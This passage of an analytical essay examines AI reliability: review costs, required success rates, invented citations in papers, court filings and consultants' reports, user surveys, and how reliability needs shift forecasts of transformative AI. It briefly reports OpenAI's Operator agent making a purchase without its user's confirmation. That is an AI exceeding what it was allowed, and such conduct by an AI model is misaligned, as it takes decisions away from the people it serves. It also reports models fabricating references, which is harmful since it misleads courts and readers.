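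If reviewing a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, even a perfect system can raise a person's output only tenfold. Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases output from 9.1 to 9.9 times what the person could do alone. To gain much more, a firm must make review faster or stop reviewing. If it stops, it suffers the full harm of every failure, and the success rate it needs may rise from 10% to 99% or more.

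An assistant can also be useful if it does only part of a job, because its user decides when to call on it. An AI that replaces a worker has to do the whole job, or at least recognize which tasks to pass to someone else. Rabanser and colleagues describe failures of software that acted without a person checking it first, such as when OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation and when a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

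The person whom AI would replace also makes mistakes and has to be paid. If the person succeeds with probability *h* and using AI instead saves *s* per task, replacement pays when

*s* > (*h* − *p*)(*V* + *L*).

For example, suppose that using AI saves $45 on a task whose success is worth $100. If an uncaught failure costs $900, a firm comes out ahead as long as the AI's success rate is less than 4.5 percentage points below the person's. If a failure costs $99,900, the gap must be less than 0.045 points. The same savings can therefore make up for far fewer extra errors when failures are very expensive.

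### Three to five nines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI must be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable to do high-stakes work on its own. By the break-even rule, this is right for work where an uncaught failure loses about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a success gains.

Safety engineers set similar or stricter targets. Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues cite a standard for safety equipment that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But these targets cover only dangerous failures, not every mistake a person makes, and designers usually meet them with backups and alarms. If a pilot misreads a dial, for example, a copilot or a warning light will usually catch the error.

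Measured human error rates are often much higher. *National observational study of prescription dispensing accuracy and safety in 50 pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003) found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, so the pharmacies were right 98.3% of the time, or about 1.8 nines. Only five of the errors were clinically important. That is about one in 900 prescriptions, or almost three nines. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimated that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error each year.

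These figures use different units, and the number of nines depends on the unit. Patel's standard for human drivers, 5.6 nines per mile, comes to 1.6 nines per year for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. A requirement of "three nines" means little without a unit, such as a mile, a prescription or a year of work.

Three nines (99.9% reliability) seems a reasonable minimum when only serious errors count, since the pharmacy figures show that people come close to it in work where mistakes can kill. If every error counted, the pharmacists would fall short too. But there is good reason to demand more of AI than of a person, because a flaw in a model can appear in thousands of pharmacies on the same day, while a confused pharmacist makes mistakes at only one. Agents were far from either standard in mid-2026, according to the tests that *AI's Reliability Gap* reviewed.

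### What AI companies report about their own work

OpenAI's researchers already use agents that fail on most long tasks. The company estimates that in October the agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate was 35%, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

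Handing over longer tasks may save more time, even though agents fail at them more often. If reviewing an attempt takes a tenth as long as the task, an agent with a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks saves about 65 minutes per task on average. With a 35% success rate on six-hour tasks, the saving is 90 minutes.

The researchers evidently find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents, but the question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says people remain central to AI development.

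The agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models for users, but the monitoring may need closer supervision. An agent that misses a fault in a training run can waste days of expensive computing, while a programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it's faulty.

EconoTimes also notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise cannot be attributed to better agents alone. Such a change could push the measured success rate up or down. For example, if an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and staff give it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, it completes 66 of the 100. A better agent might complete 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, but if staff trust it with 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones, it completes about 57. The measured success rate falls even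 though the new agent is better at both kinds of task. If staff instead learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agents.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (covered in 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). The code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

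Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. They can't be reading all of it closely. An engineer who spent eight hours a day on review would have less than 11 minutes for each batch of code the size of an engineer's daily output in 2024. Automatic tests and other models must be doing much of the checking, or mistakes in much of the code must be easy to fix.

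More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which is a closer measure of how much work the company has handed over. Anthropic used its own models' ratings to make this estimate, and people supervised the work.

Published success stories are even more selective. OpenAI said that its examples of GPT-5 helping scientists were "not a systematic sample" and that expert oversight remained essential. The examples show that the model can produce useful work under supervision, but not how often it does.

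### Invented references in published science

Scientific references show what happens when people use AI output without checking it well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

The researchers looked up each reference's title in scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. Some genuine references never match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how many went unmatched before language models were widely used and attributed only the later increase to hallucination.

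By August 2025 this increase amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The PubMed Central rate works out to about one invented reference for every seven papers. Most affected papers contained only a few, so a small group of careless authors does not explain the total.

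These percentages are not the error rates of language models, because people wrote many of the references without AI and presumably removed some AI-invented references before submitting their papers. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues provides more direct evidence about checking. They estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85% of the invented references were still there, a 15% reduction in errors that adds less than a tenth of a nine of reliability.

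Anyone can look up a cited title in a minute, but this protects readers only if someone does it, and people can check far less than they could. Invented references were less common in papers with more authors, perhaps because more people read the reference list. On arXiv, authors who cited invented works had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that invented references were leveling off, but their data end in August 2025. The newest models rarely invent references when given old prompts, so we can learn little from the audit about how often they would do so today. Authors who keep using older models could still add more invented references, and papers written with those models will keep appearing in journals for some time.

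### Court filings and consultants' reports

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with hallucinated material, typically invented cases. It listed 116 decisions in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Vaquill, a software vendor, reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. When the first such case became famous in 2023, Willison expected the publicity to teach lawyers to avoid the mistake.

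The total rose almost 19-fold in 17 months, but this does not show that models got worse. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate. If the use of AI in court grew more than 19-fold, or judges got better at spotting fabrications, the number of cases could have risen while the error rate fell. Charlotin also warns that the database does not cover every fake citation. A decision can come months after the filing, so new entries often concern older models.

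According to a passage quoted by Willison, most of the US cases came from people representing themselves rather than from lawyers. Their alternative to an unreliable assistant may be no help at all, and they are poorly equipped to check what it tells them.

Penalties for AI errors in legal briefs vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. But Judge Linda Kevins of New York pointed out that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. A lawyer who considers only the risk of a fine will therefore check too little.

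UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If a lawyer used ten independent answers from such a tool without checking them, the chance that at least one contained a hallucination would be 84% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. The measured rates come from older tools and from questions that researchers chose, so they don't show how often a current tool would mislead a lawyer.

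Consulting firms have made similar mistakes. According to Cole, an Australian government department paid Deloitte A$439,000 for a report that contained invented quotations from a real judge and cited papers that did not exist. EY pulled a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one the next month after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. Broken links are not necessarily hallucinations, and three reports are too few to show how often such firms make these mistakes. But the cases show that a large firm's internal review can miss errors that an outsider finds by looking up the sources.

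### What users say

Unreliability also causes everyday problems that never reach a court or a newspaper. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability was their most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People could name several concerns, so unreliability was not necessarily the main worry of everyone who raised it. Concern about jobs was a better predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

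More people complained that AI's unreliability harms decisions (37%) than praised AI for improving them (22%). Of those who complained, 79% had seen the problem themselves. Half of all users mentioned saving time, while nearly a fifth worried about losing it, for example because they had to check the output. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability firsthand, but they also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions, as we would expect if AI's work is useful even though it needs review.

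The survey probably understates how often unreliability makes AI useless. Everyone in it was an active user who found AI useful enough to continue, so it excluded people who had given up because of the errors.

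## Should persistent errors lengthen forecasts of transformative AI?

To predict when AI will take over some kind of work, a forecaster has to decide how long the tasks should be and how often AI must complete them successfully. The best-known forecasts concern programming and AI research, because AI that can do this work could speed up its own development. In these forecasts, the required success rate is usually 80%, far below the 99.9% to 99.999% that Narayanan and Kapoor want for high-stakes work.

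### The success rate inside the forecasts

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder." Such a system would do all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress.

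Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80% success rate for a superhuman coder as a compromise. METR takes its task times only from people's successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. An AI with the same mix of strengths as human programmers might therefore need a success rate somewhat below 50% to match them. But the models of 2025 were much more uneven than people, which suggested requiring 90% or more. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a lower rate because they expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven and better at correcting its mistakes, and because METR already published time horizons at 80%.

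Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed far more about task length. Lifland's median requirement was an 80% horizon of ten years of human work on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Lifland set a long horizon because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback. The two medians differ by a factor of about 80, which is larger than the factor of 69 between the 50% and 99% horizons under the half-life model.

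The best 80% horizon at the time was 15 minutes. If it had doubled every 4.5 months, their central estimate, it would have reached Lifland's requirement in about six years and Jurkovic's in under four. Yet both simulations gave a median of 2027, because they allowed for AI speeding up AI research and for each doubling being easier than the last. With the second effect, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so all future doublings together take at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

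If growth accelerates, the choice of success rate makes very little difference to the forecast. Raising the required rate from 80% to 99% adds 4.5 doublings, which would take 20 months at a steady pace. They would take only three months if they came after 16 doublings that were each faster than the one before.

The later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also uses the 80% horizon, to forecast an "automated coder" that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind it, wrote that he didn't know whether this would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. When he replaced accelerating growth with steady exponential growth, his model's date moved from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth at the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave 2030.

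Slow progress in reliability also directly caused about 0.6 years of a five-year delay in the forecasting model's date for a superhuman coder, because the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 had done better at 50%, but the forecasting model doesn't use that measure.

Three months later, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At a four-month doubling time, this change alone shortens his forecast by about six months. Together with faster measured growth, it moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

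METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model for relying so heavily on time horizons. One setting, which determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 99% in the title is the share of research work that AI does, not a success rate.

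By August 2026 the forecasters doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and he expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

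Uplift already includes the time engineers lose to checking and repairing AI's work, so the forecaster need not choose a success rate. But it is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure were 1.2, reaching an uplift of 20 would take 33 months instead of 21.

### Turning nines into years

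For forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend, the half-life model converts a stricter success rate into a delay. If a forecast assumes 50% success and the work needs a success rate *s*, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(ln 0.5 ÷ ln *s*).

The logarithm counts how many times the 50% horizon must double before the horizon at *s* reaches the length it had.

| Success required | Horizon is shorter by | Doublings to make up | Delay, doubling every 4 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
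|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 6.6 times | 2.7 | 11 months | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 69 times | 6.1 | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 693 times | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 99.99% | 6,931 times | 12.8 | 4.3 years | 7.4 years |

Ord made this calculation in 2025 with the seven-month doubling time and rounded the result to two years per nine. With a four-month doubling time, each nine takes 13 months.

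A forecast that already requires 80% reliability needs a smaller correction. Raising the requirement to 99% adds 18 months at the faster pace and 31 months at the slower one. That delay is substantial, but it would not turn a forecast of a few years into one of several decades.

The conversion assumes that horizons grow at the same pace at every success rate, as METR's 50% and 80% horizons have done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same pattern in cybersecurity in November 2025, estimating that both horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than that trend.

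Errors in measuring today's time horizon affect forecasts less than the choice of what horizon to require. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of about five months if horizons double every four months. Kokotajlo's range for the required horizon, one month to 100 years, spans ten doublings, or well over three years at the same rate.

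### When the conversion fails

If the trend slows, the delay grows in proportion to the doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% causes a six-year delay. *AI's Reliability Gap* gives two reasons to expect a slowdown: AI companies increasingly depend on outside investors to pay for data centers, and those data centers may soon need more power than the US grid can supply.

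The hazard rate also may not be constant. If it falls during a task according to the Weibull formula, every delay in the table must be divided by *k*, the number that sets how fast the rate falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The two-year delay for 99% becomes about 27 months at 0.9 and about 40 months at 0.6.

According to the same paper, the apparent fall may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. If most failures come from a few kinds of task, a firm can assign those to people and reach 99% success on the rest much sooner than the table implies, but choosing tasks carefully will not help if every task carries the same risk.

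The formula is least trustworthy for tasks of up to half an hour. Fithian found that the length of these tasks hardly affects their difficulty, so a model that fails on 3% of them probably fails for reasons other than length.

A fixed limit would make the calculation meaningless. Suppose that 1% of tasks fail for reasons that no improvement removes, whatever their length. The success rate is then

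0.99 × 0.5^(*t*/*T*),

which is below 99% for every task, however long the half-life *T* becomes. The delay for 99% has no bound. Yet the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would rise only from 3.1 to 3.2, far too little for METR to detect. Steady growth at 50% and 80% is therefore good evidence against a high limit and almost no evidence against a low one.

### Reasons to expect a long delay

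Karpathy's estimate of a decade rests partly on his experience that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the last. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median forecast for transformative AI is later, in 2038, but that he could not rule it out within nine months.

In early 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a scenario of slow AI progress that does not assume a fixed lower limit on error rates. Models keep improving at self-contained problems with clear right answers but remain unreliable elsewhere, and agents lose track of their plans and fall for scams. In this scenario, AI has disrupted some industries by 2035 but has not drastically changed the world.

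Newman's slow scenario relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. In Newman's scenario, AI doubles the speed of AI research, which corresponds to *f* = 50%. A tenfold gain requires 90%. Unreliability lowers *f*, because people keep the tasks they cannot trust AI to do.

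*AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff that found this kind of bottleneck among 100,000 software developers. Coding agents increased the developers' coding activity by 180% but their product releases by only 30%.

Newman also listed signs of faster progress, and several have appeared, including clearly superhuman mathematics, fewer silly mistakes, and agents that people use for tasks lasting hours. He expected tasks longer than a few hours to be especially hard in the slow scenario, and METR's results contradict that. But he also looked for progress on work without clear right answers, and the evidence there is weaker, as METR's test of evaluation designs showed.

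*Agent Economics* (2026) argues that an agent's costs grow faster than the length of its tasks. Under the half-life model, a task of length *t* takes 2^(*t*/*T*) attempts on average. Suppose an attempt costs *c* per hour of human work replaced, and a person costs *w* per hour. The agent is cheaper only if

*t* < *T* × log₂(*w*/*c*).

An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person is worth using for tasks of up to 3.3 half-lives, where a half-life is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Cutting its price by another 90% doubles the maximum task length to 6.6 half-lives. Doubling the half-life at the original price would increase the maximum length by the same amount. If someone must also review each attempt, and the review takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the task, even a free agent isn't worth using beyond 3.3 half-lives.

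The argument depends on the assumption that a failed attempt is worthless and the agent must start again. With a half-life of ten hours, an 80-hour task would then take 256 attempts on average. But if the task divides into eight ten-hour parts, with a reliable check after each, each part takes two attempts on average and the total work only doubles. The work then grows in proportion to the task's length. The argument is therefore weak for most software, though it is strong for work that nobody can check until it is finished.

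Hamilton (2026), who fitted the Weibull curves to METR's data, warns that scaling may not make agents reliable over long periods unless their hazard rate also falls more steeply during a task.

### Can AI research speed up despite the errors?

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that agents can do very long software engineering (SWE) jobs while remaining unreliable. The agent first writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program until the results improve. It makes bad decisions, but few of them ruin the job because the tests expose them and it can try again.

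Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. In two trials, agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, though the code was poor. Redwood predicted that by the end of the year the 50% horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be hours or days. That gap would matter little where agents can easily retry failed tasks.

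Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's estimate of the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. If it is automated, AI could shorten the delays in the table by working on its own reliability. If doubling the speed of research halved the time that horizons take to double, a two-year wait for 99% success would fall to one year.

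The argument's main weakness is that, by the post's own account, not much of AI research fits this description. Writing fast code to a precise specification and building internal tools come close, but most experiments are expensive to run or take judgment to design and interpret. On a hard AI research problem, the same setup made only roughly a few days' to a week's worth of progress. Redwood Research thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general ability.

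By Amdahl's law, if AI could do 30% of the research instantly and none of the rest, research would go 1.4 times as fast, and the two-year wait would fall to 17 months. The AI Futures forecasters also became more cautious about how much AI would speed up research. In their first model, they had overlooked diminishing returns to software research and assumed too much help from AI before coding was fully automated. Correcting these errors accounted for about two of the five years they added to their forecast.

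### How much each observation should count

An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. The three hypotheses here are that error rates on real work have a fixed limit near today's level, that they are falling slowly, and that they are falling steadily and fast enough for short timelines.

The rise in invented facts from o1 to o3, which drew many headlines, is only weak evidence that models are improving slowly rather than steadily. Even under steady progress, if each release has a 20% chance of doing worse than its predecessor on some prominent test, the chance that at least one of ten releases does worse is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If slow improvement raises the chance per release to 40%, the figure is 99%. Seeing at least one such release is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under slow improvement as under steady progress.

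Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency barely changed over two years, which is better evidence for the pessimists. This result is expected if there is a fixed limit and somewhat surprising if progress is steady. It could still occur under steady progress, because models become less consistent for a while when they begin to solve harder tasks, and because the study was small and may have missed an improvement.

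The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose only from about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 for GPT-5. It should have risen much more if a high fixed limit were holding back the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon kept growing. The ratio does not help to choose between slow improvement and steady progress, because both predict that it would stay fairly stable.

The newest models' consistency on easy questions is also hard to explain with a fixed limit, unless the limit applies to real work but not to easy questions. A forecaster might estimate the probability of each observation as follows.

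| Observation | Fixed limit | Slow improvement | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation invents more facts | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Agents' consistency nearly flat for two years | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Fairly stable ratio of 50% to 80% horizons | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Near-perfect consistency on easy questions | 10% | 40% | 70% |

A forecaster who starts with equal confidence in each hypothesis and treats the observations as independent can find the updated probabilities by multiplying down the columns. After the first three rows, they are 23% for a fixed limit, 52% for slow improvement and 25% for steady progress. The last row changes them to 6%, 52% and 43%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show which judgments matter.

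Other evidence suggests that forecasters who rely on trends have not been consistently too optimistic. In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member found that her software forecasts for all of 2026 looked much too conservative within about two months.

To see the effect on a timeline, take a forecaster who ignores reliability and puts the chance of transformative AI at 40% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2032. Suppose slow improvement delays it by two years, a fixed limit blocks it, and steady progress changes nothing. With the final probabilities above, the chance by the end of 2032 falls to

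0.43 × 60% + 0.52 × 40% + 0.06 × 0% ≈ 46%.

Someone who thinks results on easy questions are not evidence about real work would leave out the last row. The chance of a fixed limit would then stay at 23%, and the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2032 would fall to 36%.
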